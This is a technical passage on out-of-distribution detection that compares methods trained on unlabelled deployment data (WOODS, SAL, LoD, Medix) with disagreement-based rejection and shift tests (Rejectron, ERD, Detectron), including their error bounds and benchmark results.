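Unlabelled deployment inputs can also train the detector itself, because they include the outliers that the system actually receives. The usual description of this mixture of ID and OOD inputs is Huber's contamination model of 1964. Each deployment input comes from the OOD distribution with probability $\pi$, the contamination fraction, and from the ID distribution otherwise:

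$$p_{\text{wild}}(x) = (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)$$

The subscript comes from the research papers, which call these inputs "wild data".

### The density ratio without labels

Dividing both sides by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\, r(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the OOD-to-ID ratio, the best possible score for known outliers. With $\pi = 0.1$, an input with $r = 20$ gets 2.9 and an input with $r = 0$ gets 0.9. With $\pi = 0.3$ they get 6.7 and 0.7, in the same order. The right side rises with $r(x)$ for any positive $\pi$, so ranking by the deployment-to-ID ratio is the best ranking for the outliers that are actually arriving. The deployer needs neither OOD labels nor the value of $\pi$, and can set the threshold on fresh ID inputs as before.

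The ratio is hard to estimate. Suppose a network learns to tell deployment inputs from ID training inputs, with equal numbers of each. Its ideal output is the ratio divided by one plus the ratio. At $\pi = 0.1$, this is 0.74 for the first input and 0.47 for the second. At $\pi = 0.01$, the outputs are 0.54 and 0.50, so the network has to learn from a tiny difference in frequency. A large network can also memorise which source each training image came from, and so get a perfect training score without learning anything about outliers.

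Sampling error grows in the same way. A detector that rejects a share $a$ of ID inputs and a share $c$ of outliers rejects $(1-\pi)a + \pi c$ of deployment inputs. Estimating $c$ from that total requires dividing by $\pi$, which magnifies any error. If $a$ is 5% and $c$ is 80%, an estimate of $c$ from 1,000 deployment inputs has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points at $\pi = 0.1$ and 74 points at $\pi = 0.01$, even if the deployer knows $a$ and $\pi$ exactly.

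### WOODS

Among detectors with the same false-alarm rate, the one that rejects the most deployment inputs also catches the most outliers. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduces WOODS, a training method based on this fact. WOODS trains the classifier and the detector together to accept as few deployment inputs as possible while keeping false alarms and classification loss below set limits.

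WOODS uses the energy score, written $E(x)$ here, and rejects inputs with positive energy. Counts of rejected inputs change in jumps, which gradient training cannot use, so the sigmoid $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ replaces them. With $m$ deployment inputs $\tilde{x}_i$ and $n$ labelled ID inputs $x_j$, the problem is

$$\min \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \sigma\big(-wE(\tilde{x}_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \sigma\big(wE(x_j)\big) \le \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} -\log p_{y_j}(x_j) \le \tau$$

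where the network also learns the slope $w$. Ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free, but here the first two terms push it up for ID inputs and down for whatever else is in the stream.

The algorithm is a version of the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns limits into penalties:

1. Start from a trained classifier.
2. Draw a batch of labelled ID inputs and a batch of deployment inputs, and take a gradient step on the objective plus the penalties.
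3. After each pass through the data, update a multiplier for each limit, which makes a violated limit count for more.
4. If a limit is still exceeded by more than a tolerance, multiply its penalty weight by a constant $\gamma > 1$.

For two ID classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the sigmoid version of the miss rate exceeds the best possible value by at most a constant times $(\epsilon_n + \epsilon_m)/\pi$. The error terms $\epsilon_n$ and $\epsilon_m$ shrink with more inputs but grow with the flexibility of the network. They concede that the theoretical measure of flexibility is too large to be useful for deep networks, but argue that weight decay, a low learning rate and the classification task limit the network's flexibility in practice.

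The WOODS experiments split the CIFAR training images into halves of 25,000. One half kept its labels and the other was mixed with OOD images, usually at $\pi = 0.1$. The main test used different images from the same OOD dataset. On CIFAR-100, WOODS accepted 11.5% of the outliers at the usual threshold, compared with 72.1% for the energy score of an ordinary network. Its classification accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary network. A variant called WOODS-alt, which adds a small separate network for detection, accepted 7.8% of the outliers.

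Most of the improvement came from the data. Outlier Exposure accepted only 18.9% when it trained on the same mixture, even though it treats every deployment image as an outlier and 90% of them are ordinary. This test resembles Lee and Kang's "within" protocol with the OOD labels removed. It is fair for a deployer whose future outliers will look like those already collected, but it gives no evidence about other outliers.

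### SAL

Instead of training on the whole mixture, a deployer can first pick out the likely outliers. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, do this with a method called SAL, for "separate and learn":

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID inputs and compute the average gradient $\bar{g}$ of its loss, which describes how the weights would have to change to fit those inputs better.
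2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ for each deployment input, treating the predicted class as correct.
3. Find the direction $v$, of length one, along which the differences $g_i - \bar{g}$ have the largest total squared length.
4. Score each deployment input by $\big((g_i - \bar{g}) \cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Mark inputs that score above a threshold $T$ as candidate outliers. About 95% of ID inputs should score below $T$.
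6. Train a detector to separate the labelled ID inputs from the candidates, together with the classifier.

The last-layer gradient for class $c$ is $(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = \hat{y}])\,\phi(x)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class. It is nearly zero when the classifier is confident. The filter therefore flags outliers that the classifier labels with low confidence, but it tends to let through those labelled with high confidence, which MSP also misses.

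With CIFAR-100 as ID data and Textures as the outliers, at $\pi = 0.1$, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly marked 3.7% of the ID images. From 1,000 deployment images, it would therefore select about 70 outliers and 33 ID images, so outliers would make up 68% of the selected images, compared with 10% of all the deployment images.

The detector trained on these candidates accepted 5.7% of new Textures images, while the filter score on its own accepted 36.4%. This gain does not follow from the ratio argument, because no candidate scores below $T$, so an ideal classifier would treat every input below $T$ as ID, including the outliers that the filter missed. SAL does better because the network generalises from the candidates to images that resemble them.

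The table compares average FPR95, in percent, over the same five OOD datasets. The outliers in the deployment mixture came from the test dataset in the "same" columns and from the 300K Random Images collection in the "new" columns. The detectors in the first three rows use no deployment inputs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, same | CIFAR-10, new | CIFAR-100, same | CIFAR-100, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
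| MSP | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Energy | 32.9 | 32.9 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| ASH | 17.0 | 17.0 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Outlier Exposure | 7.4 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 73.6 |
| WOODS | 3.8 | 9.6 | 11.5 | 54.3 |
| SAL | 0.7 | 7.5 | 1.9 | not reported |

SAL's largest gain over WOODS-alt on CIFAR-100 was on photographs of places, where its FPR95 was 3.5%, compared with 29.6% for WOODS-alt. SAL's classification accuracy was 73.7%, lower than the ordinary network's. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to SAL having half as many labelled images.

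Near-OOD data remain much harder to detect. When CIFAR-10 was the ID data and CIFAR-100 classes supplied the outliers in both the mixture and the test, SAL accepted 24.5% of the outliers and WOODS accepted 38.9%. When half of the CIFAR-100 classes were ID and the other half OOD, SAL accepted 29.7% and WOODS 41.3%.

### SAL's error bound

Du and colleagues prove limits on both of the filter's errors. With probability at least 0.9, and under conditions on the loss and the sample sizes, the share of ID inputs that the filter wrongly marks satisfies

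$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{8\beta_1}{T} R^* + O\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\Big) + O\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\pi)m}}\Big)$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest average loss that the classifier could achieve on ID data, $\beta_1$ measures how quickly the gradient can change and $d$ is the number of weights. The bound on missed outliers is

$$\text{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le \delta(T) + O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{d}{\pi^2 n}}\Big) + \text{a similar term that shrinks with } m$$

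The main error $\delta(T)$ is zero if the discrepancy $\zeta$ between the gradients of deployment and ID data is at least $2.011\sqrt{8\beta_1 R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$. Du and colleagues measured a $\zeta$ of 2.49 at $\pi = 0.5$, far above the 0.71 required if $R^*$ is zero. Another theorem extends the guarantee to the final detector when the filter's errors are small.

These bounds show what the method depends on, but they probably guarantee little for the networks in the experiments. A modern network usually has far more weights than the 25,000 labelled images used here, so $\sqrt{d/n}$ exceeds one and the bound on an error rate is uninformative. Du and colleagues also assume that $R^*$ is close to zero, citing work on networks with many weights. Their CIFAR-100 classifier gets about a quarter of ordinary test images wrong, which does little to support this assumption.

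The measured errors follow the predicted pattern. As $\pi$ rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the share of Textures images that the filter missed fell from 37% to 20%, and above 0.5 it rose again. The final FPR95 stayed between 5.6% and 5.9% throughout.

### LoD

SAL's filter needs a threshold, which Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) try to remove in *LoD*. They add an extra class to the $K$ known ones, label every deployment input as that class, and train a classifier on all $K+1$ classes. The extra label is right for outliers but wrong for ordinary inputs, which look like labelled images of the known classes. The loss therefore tends to fall quickly for outliers, and to stay higher and fluctuate more for ordinary inputs. *LoD* averages each deployment input's loss over training, splits the averages into two clusters with K-means, and takes the low-loss cluster as candidate outliers. It then trains a detector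 much as SAL does.

The density ratio shows why this can work. LoD's training loss gives equal weight to the labelled inputs and the deployment inputs, so an ideal network gives the extra class a probability equal to the deployment-to-labelled density ratio divided by one plus that ratio. At $\pi = 0.1$, a deployment input with $r = 20$ has a loss of 0.30 and one with $r = 0$ has a loss of 0.75. However, a network that trains for long enough can memorise the wrong labels, which closes the gap between these losses.

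Geng and colleagues also argue that outliers strongly influence training. Their derivation averages the loss separately over the outliers and the ordinary deployment inputs, which gives both groups full weight. In the loss that LoD minimises, the outliers have only weight $\pi$ in the deployment term, so when $\pi$ is small they influence training less than Geng and colleagues claim.

K-means still sets a threshold halfway between the two cluster averages, and the threshold's position depends on $\pi$. Suppose the ordinary inputs' losses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Separating the outliers gives tighter clusters than cutting the ordinary group in half only if the outliers' average loss is at least about $3.4s$ from the ordinary average at $\pi = 0.1$, or $8.8s$ at $\pi = 0.01$. If the stream contains no outliers, K-means still returns two clusters, and LoD would train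 its detector to reject ordinary inputs.

### Medix

Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, return to gradients but use medians, which a few extreme values cannot move far. They start from a test in which they added house numbers to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the number of outliers grew, the median gradient of the mixture, taken separately for every weight, moved steadily away from the average ID gradient. Medix tries to reverse this movement:

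1. Compute the distance between the median gradient of the deployment inputs and the average ID gradient.
2. Leave out each deployment input in turn and record how much the distance falls.
3. Remove the $k$ inputs with the largest falls and mark them as candidate outliers.
4. Repeat until the largest remaining fall is no more than $\epsilon$ or the procedure reaches its iteration limit.

The candidates then train a detector as in SAL.

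A median depends on which side of it a value lies, but hardly on how far away the value is. Removing either 4 or 100 from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 changes the median from 3 to 2.5. A very unusual gradient therefore stands out only if it lies on the informative side of the median for many weights at once.

Abbas and colleagues report that Medix lowers average FPR95 relative to WOODS by 1.32 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.60 points on CIFAR-10. They also report a 40.98-point reduction on CIFAR-100 relative to KNN+, a nearest-neighbour detector that uses a differently trained network. Subtracting the CIFAR-100 gains from the baseline values that Du and colleagues give would put Medix at 6.5% based on WOODS but 5.4% based on KNN+. At least one baseline value must therefore differ between the two papers, so these gains can't be compared directly with SAL's.

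The guarantee on wrongly discarded ID inputs is weak. It concerns an ideal filter that knows how many deployment inputs are ID, while the actual algorithm only approximates that filter and does not know the number. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the ideal filter satisfies

$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{2}{(1-\pi)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

At $\pi = 0.1$, with 10,000 inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 14.5%. A filter that discarded as many inputs as there are outliers, but chose them at random, would lose about 10% of the ID inputs, and no filter that discards that number can lose much more than 11.1%. This 11.1% is the second term of the limit, the number of outliers divided by the number of ID inputs.

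### The constants that remain

As published, WOODS needs OOD labels for tuning. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried two values of $\gamma$ and three learning rates for the multipliers, and validated on known OOD images as well as ID images. The other settings don't require outliers. They fixed the false-alarm limit $\alpha$ at 0.05 and set $\tau$ to twice the loss of the original classifier. The tolerance was also 0.05, so the penalty stops growing once the sigmoid version of the false-alarm rate falls below 0.10. A deployer should still set the final threshold on fresh ID inputs.

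An appendix to the WOODS paper describes a way around the labels:

1. Train one detector for each candidate setting.
2. Set each detector's threshold so that it rejects 5% of held-out ID inputs.
3. Choose the detector that rejects the most held-out deployment inputs.

Suppose two detectors each reject 5% of inliers, but one rejects 11% of the deployment inputs and the other 9%. If the fraction of outliers is $\pi = 0.1$, they catch 65% and 45% of the outliers. The deployer can tell that the first is better without knowing $\pi$. The rejection rate also puts a lower limit on $\pi$, because apart from sampling error, a detector can reject 11% only if at least 6.3% of the inputs are outliers.

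The same procedure could choose ASH's percentile or MahaVar's $\alpha$, using outliers from the deployment environment rather than held-out classes. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that it works with enough data, but they don't test it. Their error term again contains $1/\pi$, so a deployer with few outliers may choose a setting based on noise.

SAL can run without OOD labels. Its filter threshold comes from ID data, and a deployer can copy the weight of 10 on the detection loss, which Du and colleagues don't justify in their training details. They compare different numbers of gradient directions using Textures as the OOD data. One direction gives an FPR95 of 5.7% and six give 7.8%, so the OOD results support their choice of one, although the difference is small.

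LoD's algorithm takes no OOD labels either, but someone has to choose the training length and the ratio of labelled to deployment inputs in each batch. Training length matters most, since it determines how many wrong labels the network memorises. Medix requires choosing $k$, $\epsilon$ and the iteration limit. Because $\epsilon$ is a change in distance between gradients, a good value for one network may be wrong for another, as with MahaVar's $\alpha$. A deployer could run the filter on fresh ID inputs and raise $\epsilon$ until it removes very few of them, but this would not determine $k$.

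### Outliers that were not in the stream

The numerator of the ratio describes the outliers that arrived during collection. When the test outliers came from other sources, WOODS's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 11.5% to 54.3%. On house numbers it rose from 0.5% to 71.7%. ASH, which uses no deployment inputs, averaged 42.8%, so in that setting the mixture helped less than a good choice of score. On CIFAR-10, WOODS still did better than ASH on new outliers, at 9.6% against 17.0%.

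Adding outliers to the unlabelled data helps less when they differ from the outliers seen at test time. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, raising the outlier fraction $\pi$ from 0.05 to 1 lowered WOODS's FPR95 from 62.5% to 45.6% on new images from the collection that supplied the training outliers, but only from 74.5% to 62.1% on images of house numbers.

Even a change in preprocessing can affect detection. When Du and colleagues trained SAL with cropped TinyImageNet images in the mixture and tested it on resized ones, it accepted 43.1% of them. When they trained it with resized images and tested it on cropped ones, it accepted 19.3%.

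WOODS has some protection against new outliers because its energy score already detects some outliers before training. WOODS-alt starts with a detector no better than guessing and learns to detect outliers only from the mixture. Katz-Samuels and colleagues expected WOODS-alt to do worse on new outliers, and it did in some experiments. A deployer should therefore keep an ordinary constant-free score running alongside a detector trained on deployment inputs, and test that detector on inputs from a later period than its training data.

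### Ordinary inputs that change

The contamination model assumes that ordinary deployment inputs still follow the training distribution. If their density has changed to $p'_{\text{in}}$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{p_{\text{wild}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi)\,\frac{p'_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} + \pi\, r(x)$$

and anything that has become more common looks more foreign. Suppose influenza accounts for 10% of a hospital's training scans but 30% of its ordinary scans in winter. At $\pi = 0.1$, a typical influenza scan then has a ratio of 2.7, close to the 2.9 of an outlier with $r = 20$. A detector with a 5% false-alarm limit on the old data could use its whole allowance on influenza and reject half of those scans. It would then reject 15% of ordinary winter scans, although every one of them belongs to a class that the classifier knows.

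A new scanner has a similar effect. The impossibility proof in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* means that more unlabelled data will not solve the problem. If the new class proportions are known, a deployer can correct for them by reweighting the labelled training data. For other changes, someone has to label a sample of recent inputs, or at least test whether the shift harms the classifier.

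### Planted inputs

Anyone who can send inputs to the system can also influence what the detector learns. An attacker can get ordinary inputs of some kind rejected by sending many copies of them during collection, which has the same effect as the rise in cases during the influenza season.

Hiding an outlier is harder, because sending it often makes it easier to detect. The attacker can instead use up the detector's false-alarm allowance on other inputs. Suppose the outliers have $r = 20$, so their ratio is 2.9 at $\pi = 0.1$. The attacker picks a region that contains 5% of ID inputs and no outliers, and plants inputs there. Once the planted inputs make up more than about 9% of the stream, the region's ratio exceeds that of the outliers. The best detector with a 5% false-alarm rate then rejects the region and accepts the outliers.

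Attacks on filters may need fewer planted inputs. SAL chooses its direction by adding up squared gradient lengths, so if 1% of the inputs have gradients 20 times as long as the rest, they contribute about four times as much to the total as all the others combined and could turn the direction away from the real outliers. The median in Medix limits the influence of each planted input, but a large enough group on one side can still move it. Limiting how many training inputs come from any one sender would make all these attacks harder, as would checking a sample of the candidate outliers by hand before each retraining.

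## Rejection and shift tests based on disagreement between classifiers

A detector trained on deployment inputs tends to reject whatever has become more common, even influenza scans that the classifier already labels correctly. Another approach rejects an input only if the labelled data do not determine its class, which it checks by searching for classifiers that all fit the ID labels but disagree on that input.

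Suppose two classifiers are trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest scans. Every training scan of a pneumonia patient shows a white patch in the lung and the metal tag of a portable scanner, and scans of healthy patients show neither. Classifier A uses only the patch, and classifier B uses only the tag.

| Patch | Tag | Training label | Answer of A | Answer of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
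| no | no | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| yes | no | none | pneumonia | healthy |
| no | yes | none | healthy | pneumonia |

Neither classifier makes mistakes on the training data. A doctor knows that A is right, but the labels support B equally well. A cautious system therefore rejects scans like those in the last two rows and classifies the others. If pneumonia becomes three times as common in winter, A and B still agree on the typical cases, so the system keeps classifying them.

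Classifiers can agree on a wrong answer. If a new lung disease also caused white patches in patients scanned with the portable machine, both classifiers would label it pneumonia. The result also depends on which classifiers are compared. A classifier that had memorised the training scans could give any answer on other scans, and a system that included it might reject every new scan.

### Rejectron

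*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron. Its guarantee holds for any distribution of deployment inputs, and a version of the guarantee holds even if an attacker who knows the classifier picks those inputs. Rejectron needs $n$ labelled inputs from the training distribution $P$, $n$ unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution $Q$, and a fixed set $H$ of permitted binary classifiers. Some classifier $f$ in $H$ must correctly label every training and deployment input.

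1. Find a classifier $h$ in $H$ that makes no errors on the labelled inputs, and start by accepting everything.
2. Search $H$ for the classifier $c$ with the highest value of $u - \Lambda v$. Here $u$ is the share of unlabelled inputs that the system still accepts and on which $c$ and $h$ differ, $v$ is the share of labelled inputs on which they differ, and $\Lambda = n + 1$.
3. If this value is at most $\epsilon$, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which $c$ and $h$ differ, including future ones, and return to step 2.

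The weight $\Lambda$ ensures that $c$ fits the labels. The penalty for a single disagreement on a labelled input is $(n+1)/n$, which is more than the total reward for disagreeing on all the unlabelled inputs. Each round rejects more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the unlabelled inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

If $H$ contains only A and B, step 1 picks one of them and step 2 finds the other. Rejectron then rejects the conflicting scans if they make up more than $\epsilon$ of the deployment inputs.

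The limit on errors holds because $f$ is itself a candidate in step 2. It agrees with $h$ on all labelled inputs, so its penalty is zero. If more than a share $\epsilon$ of the unlabelled inputs were accepted by the system but misclassified by $h$, then $f$ would disagree with $h$ on exactly those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Let $\text{rej}_P$ be the share of inputs from $P$ that the system rejects, and $\text{err}_Q$ the share of inputs from $Q$ that it accepts and gets wrong. If the user sets $\epsilon = \epsilon^*$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

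$$\text{err}_Q \le 2\epsilon^*, \qquad \text{rej}_P \le \epsilon^*, \qquad \epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

The number $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on nine features, $d$ is 10. With 100,000 inputs of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$, the system rejects at most 9.9% of ordinary inputs and gets at most 19.9% of deployment inputs wrong. Lowering $\epsilon^*$ to 1% takes about 14 million inputs of each kind. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some sets $H$, no algorithm can improve on the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs.

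The guarantee limits rejections on $P$ rather than $Q$ because $Q$ might consist entirely of inputs whose class the training labels do not determine. It still limits rejections of familiar inputs that become more common. If an input type is at most $k$ times as common in deployment as in training, its rejections make up at most $k \cdot \text{rej}_P$ of the deployment inputs. The influenza scans in the earlier example were 2.7 times as common in deployment as in training, so with $\text{rej}_P$ at 1%, rejected influenza scans would make up at most 2.7% of the deployment inputs.

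This result is consistent with the earlier impossibility results because it limits wrong answers but does not guarantee that foreign inputs will be recognised. An input from an unknown class has no correct label among the two that $H$ allows, so the guarantee does not cover it. Noisy labels also weaken the guarantee. If the best classifier in $H$ has an error rate of $\eta$ on both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. For an $\eta$ of 2%, this limit is 5%.

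Goldwasser and colleagues ran two experiments with a classifier of eight lower-case handwritten letters. Half of the deployment inputs were near-copies of letters that the classifier had got wrong in the first experiment, and capitals in the second. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of only 0.8% with the capitals but failed on the near-copies. A simple variant of Rejectron did well in both experiments, but it just trained a model to tell training inputs from deployment inputs and rejected those that the model most clearly identified as deployment inputs. This is the density-ratio approach again, so the experiments do not show how well searching for disagreeing classifiers works.

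### The cost of the search

Step 2 assumes a solver that finds the best classifier in $H$. Goldwasser and colleagues use an ordinary training routine as the solver by copying every labelled input $n+1$ times, which produces about 100 million examples when $n$ is 10,000. They assume that the routine finds the classifier with the fewest errors, which can be very hard even when $H$ is simple.

Later work reduces these demands. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) builds on reliable learning, in which the learner must almost never make one type of error, such as false positives, even if it makes more of the other type. Rejectron's search is similarly one-sided, since it must almost never disagree on a labelled input. A practitioner can approximate a reliable learner with any standard classifier, for example by giving the negative examples much more weight. *Tolerant Algorithms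 for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) claims the first complete algorithms for this kind of rejection whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows. They cover several basic sets of classifiers, including linear ones.

The bound is useless for a large neural network, because if the network can fit any labels on $n$ inputs, then $d$ is at least $n$ and $\epsilon^*$ is greater than one. Researchers who use disagreement between networks therefore have to restrict the networks in some other way.

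### Networks that use different features

Two methods from 2022 train several networks to agree on the labelled data and differ on unlabelled inputs, mainly to find features that a single network would ignore. One of them, DivDis (*Diversify and Disambiguate*), then uses a few labelled deployment inputs to choose among the networks. In the pneumonia example, one labelled scan with a tag but no patch would be enough to choose A over B.

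*Agree to Disagree* (2022) also reports that its method, D-BAT, improves uncertainty estimates and OOD detection. But according to the paper, D-BAT can fail when the unlabelled inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data, because the networks can then disagree without using different features.

Suppose all deployment scans come from a new machine that adds a grey border. A second network could use the patch as A does but reverse its answer whenever it detects a border. It would fit every label and disagree with A on every deployment scan, without using the tag. The disagreement would then show only that the scans come from a new machine, even if A classifies all of them correctly.

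### Ensembles with regularised disagreement

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, make use of this shortcut to detect unknown classes. Their method, ERD, starts from a trained classifier and a set of unlabelled deployment inputs, the same mixture of ID and OOD inputs as in the contamination model:

1. Choose $K$ different classes, one for each network in the ensemble.
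2. For each network, give the chosen class as a label to every unlabelled input.
3. Train a copy of the classifier on these inputs and the correctly labelled ID inputs together.
4. Keep the version of each copy that has the highest accuracy on held-out ID labels.

The OOD score is the average distance between the softmax outputs of every pair of networks:

$$s(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{1}{2} \sum_c \big| p_c^{(i)}(x) - p_c^{(j)}(x) \big|$$

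The pairwise score is 1 if three networks confidently classify an unknown animal as a cat, a dog and a horse, and 0 if all three classify an ordinary bird as a bird. It is also 0 if all three give an ordinary image equal probabilities of being a cat or a dog. The entropy of the averaged probabilities, a common score for ensembles, would flag that image. Over six pairs of datasets, ERD's AUROC averaged 94% with the pairwise score and 77% with entropy.

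Early stopping in step 4 is essential. As with LoD, the network learns the arbitrary label sooner for unknown inputs than for ID inputs. If that label is "cat", longer training makes the network label ID images of dogs as cats too, and its accuracy on held-out ID images drops. With the digits 0 to 4 as ID and 5 to 9 as unknown, this drop began after seven passes through the data.

ERD therefore controls disagreement through the length of training rather than through a weight that must be tuned, and ID labels determine when to stop. Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the inputs form well-separated clusters of similar size. For deep networks, the evidence is experimental.

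The table gives AUROC in percent when half of a dataset's classes are ID and the other half are unknown. The separate detector is a binary classifier trained to tell labelled ID inputs from unlabelled ones, also with early stopping.

| Dataset split into known and unknown classes | Ordinary ensemble | 2018 Mahalanobis, tuned on test outliers | Separate detector | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 92 | 92 | 81 | 95 |
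| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 79 | 85 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78 | 72 | 66 | 81 |

On far OOD data, such as house numbers for a CIFAR classifier, ERD and the separate detector both reached nearly 100%, so ERD's advantage is in near OOD detection. There it beat even a Mahalanobis detector tuned on the test outliers. One method that was given the exact contamination fraction did slightly better on SVHN, at 96%.

Even ERD would raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of images from unknown classes, it would have to reject 43% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 59% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images. The experiments also favoured it, since half of the unlabelled inputs were OOD and the test outliers came from the same classes as those OOD inputs. ERD needs at least a few examples of each novelty among the unlabelled inputs, and Țifrea and colleagues do not recommend it for isolated outliers.

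On a benchmark of X-rays, retinal images and tissue images, ERD reached an average AUROC of 91%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. It was evaluated on the same unlabelled images used to train the ensemble, so the result applies to sorting a batch already collected, not to new patients.

ERD also flags images of known classes when the images have changed. With 500 clean and 500 severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the unlabelled set, its average AUROC was 99%. Țifrea and colleagues count this as a success, and a hospital might want to know about such damage. But the ensemble would probably also flag images from a new scanner, even if the classifier labelled them correctly. A flexible network can learn an arbitrary label for any group of inputs it can distinguish from the rest, so ERD lacks the protection against flagging harmless changes that A and B provided.

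### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, use disagreement to judge a whole batch of unlabelled inputs. Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Their test, Detectron, looks for shifts that could make a deployed classifier $f$ less accurate:

1. Train a copy $g$ of the classifier to keep fitting the labelled ID data but to disagree with $f$ on the batch.
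2. Stop after a fixed amount of training, or earlier if performance on held-out ID data drops by more than 5%.
3. Remove the inputs on which $f$ and $g$ disagree, and train another copy on the rest. Use at most five copies.
4. Record the share of the original batch on which any copy disagreed with $f$.
5. Repeat the whole procedure on 100 batches of fresh ID inputs of the same size, and raise the alarm if the deployment batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of theirs.

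The 100 calibration runs give the null distribution, the range of disagreement to expect without a shift. They are necessary because Detectron trains the copies on the same inputs it uses to measure disagreement, so some disagreement arises even in an ordinary batch. A hospital can do these runs before deployment. With only 100 runs, the actual false-alarm rate could easily differ from 5% by two or three points.

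The disagreement loss spreads probability over all the classes that $f$ did not choose. With $N$ classes and $g_c(x)$ as the probability that the copy gives to class $c$, it is

$$\tilde{\ell}(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{c \ne f(x)} \log g_c(x)$$

If $f$ chooses the third of three classes, probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a loss of 2.30. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give 0.69, the lowest possible value. Maximising the ordinary cross-entropy instead would make training unstable, because it has no upper limit.

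For a batch of $m$ inputs, Ginsberg and colleagues give the disagreement loss a weight of $1/(m+1)$ and report that it needs no tuning. Suppose each correct answer on a labelled example earns one point and, in a batch of 50, each disagreement earns 1/51. Disagreeing on the whole batch then earns only 50/51 of a point, so the copy should never give up a correct labelled answer to gain disagreement. Rejectron's weight of $n+1$ rests on the same reasoning. This argument is only a guide, because training minimises cross-entropy and does not count correct answers. For one small network, the whole batch appeared in every training step, so they also divided the weight by the number of steps in each pass through the data.

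### Detection rates on small batches

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that reduce performance:

- CIFAR-10.1 is a new collection of images for the CIFAR-10 classes. They look much like the originals, but accuracy fell from 87% to 77%.
- Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue. A classifier trained on three hospitals fell from 93% to 81% accuracy at another hospital.
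- UCI Heart Disease contains patient records. Boosted decision trees trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary fell from an AUROC of 88% to 70% on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.

The table shows how often each test detected the shift, in percent, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Each cell gives the results for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The entropy version of Detectron compares the entropy of the averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements.

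| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 | 11 / 36 / 66 |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 | 15 / 51 / 98 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

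Relative Mahalanobis did no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1, although the classifier made many more mistakes there. Detectron's advantage is largest on small batches from Camelyon17. On 10 or 20 CIFAR-10.1 images, it is not clearly better than an ordinary ensemble, because the standard error of the detection rates is around five points. Other tests catch up as batches grow. On the heart data, the classifier that tells old inputs from new matched Detectron at about 40 patients.

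Performance dropped in all three cases, so these results do not show whether Detectron would also flag harmless shifts. Images from the new Camelyon17 hospital have visibly higher contrast, and Detectron may have responded to the contrast itself. A useful control would be a visible shift that does not affect accuracy.

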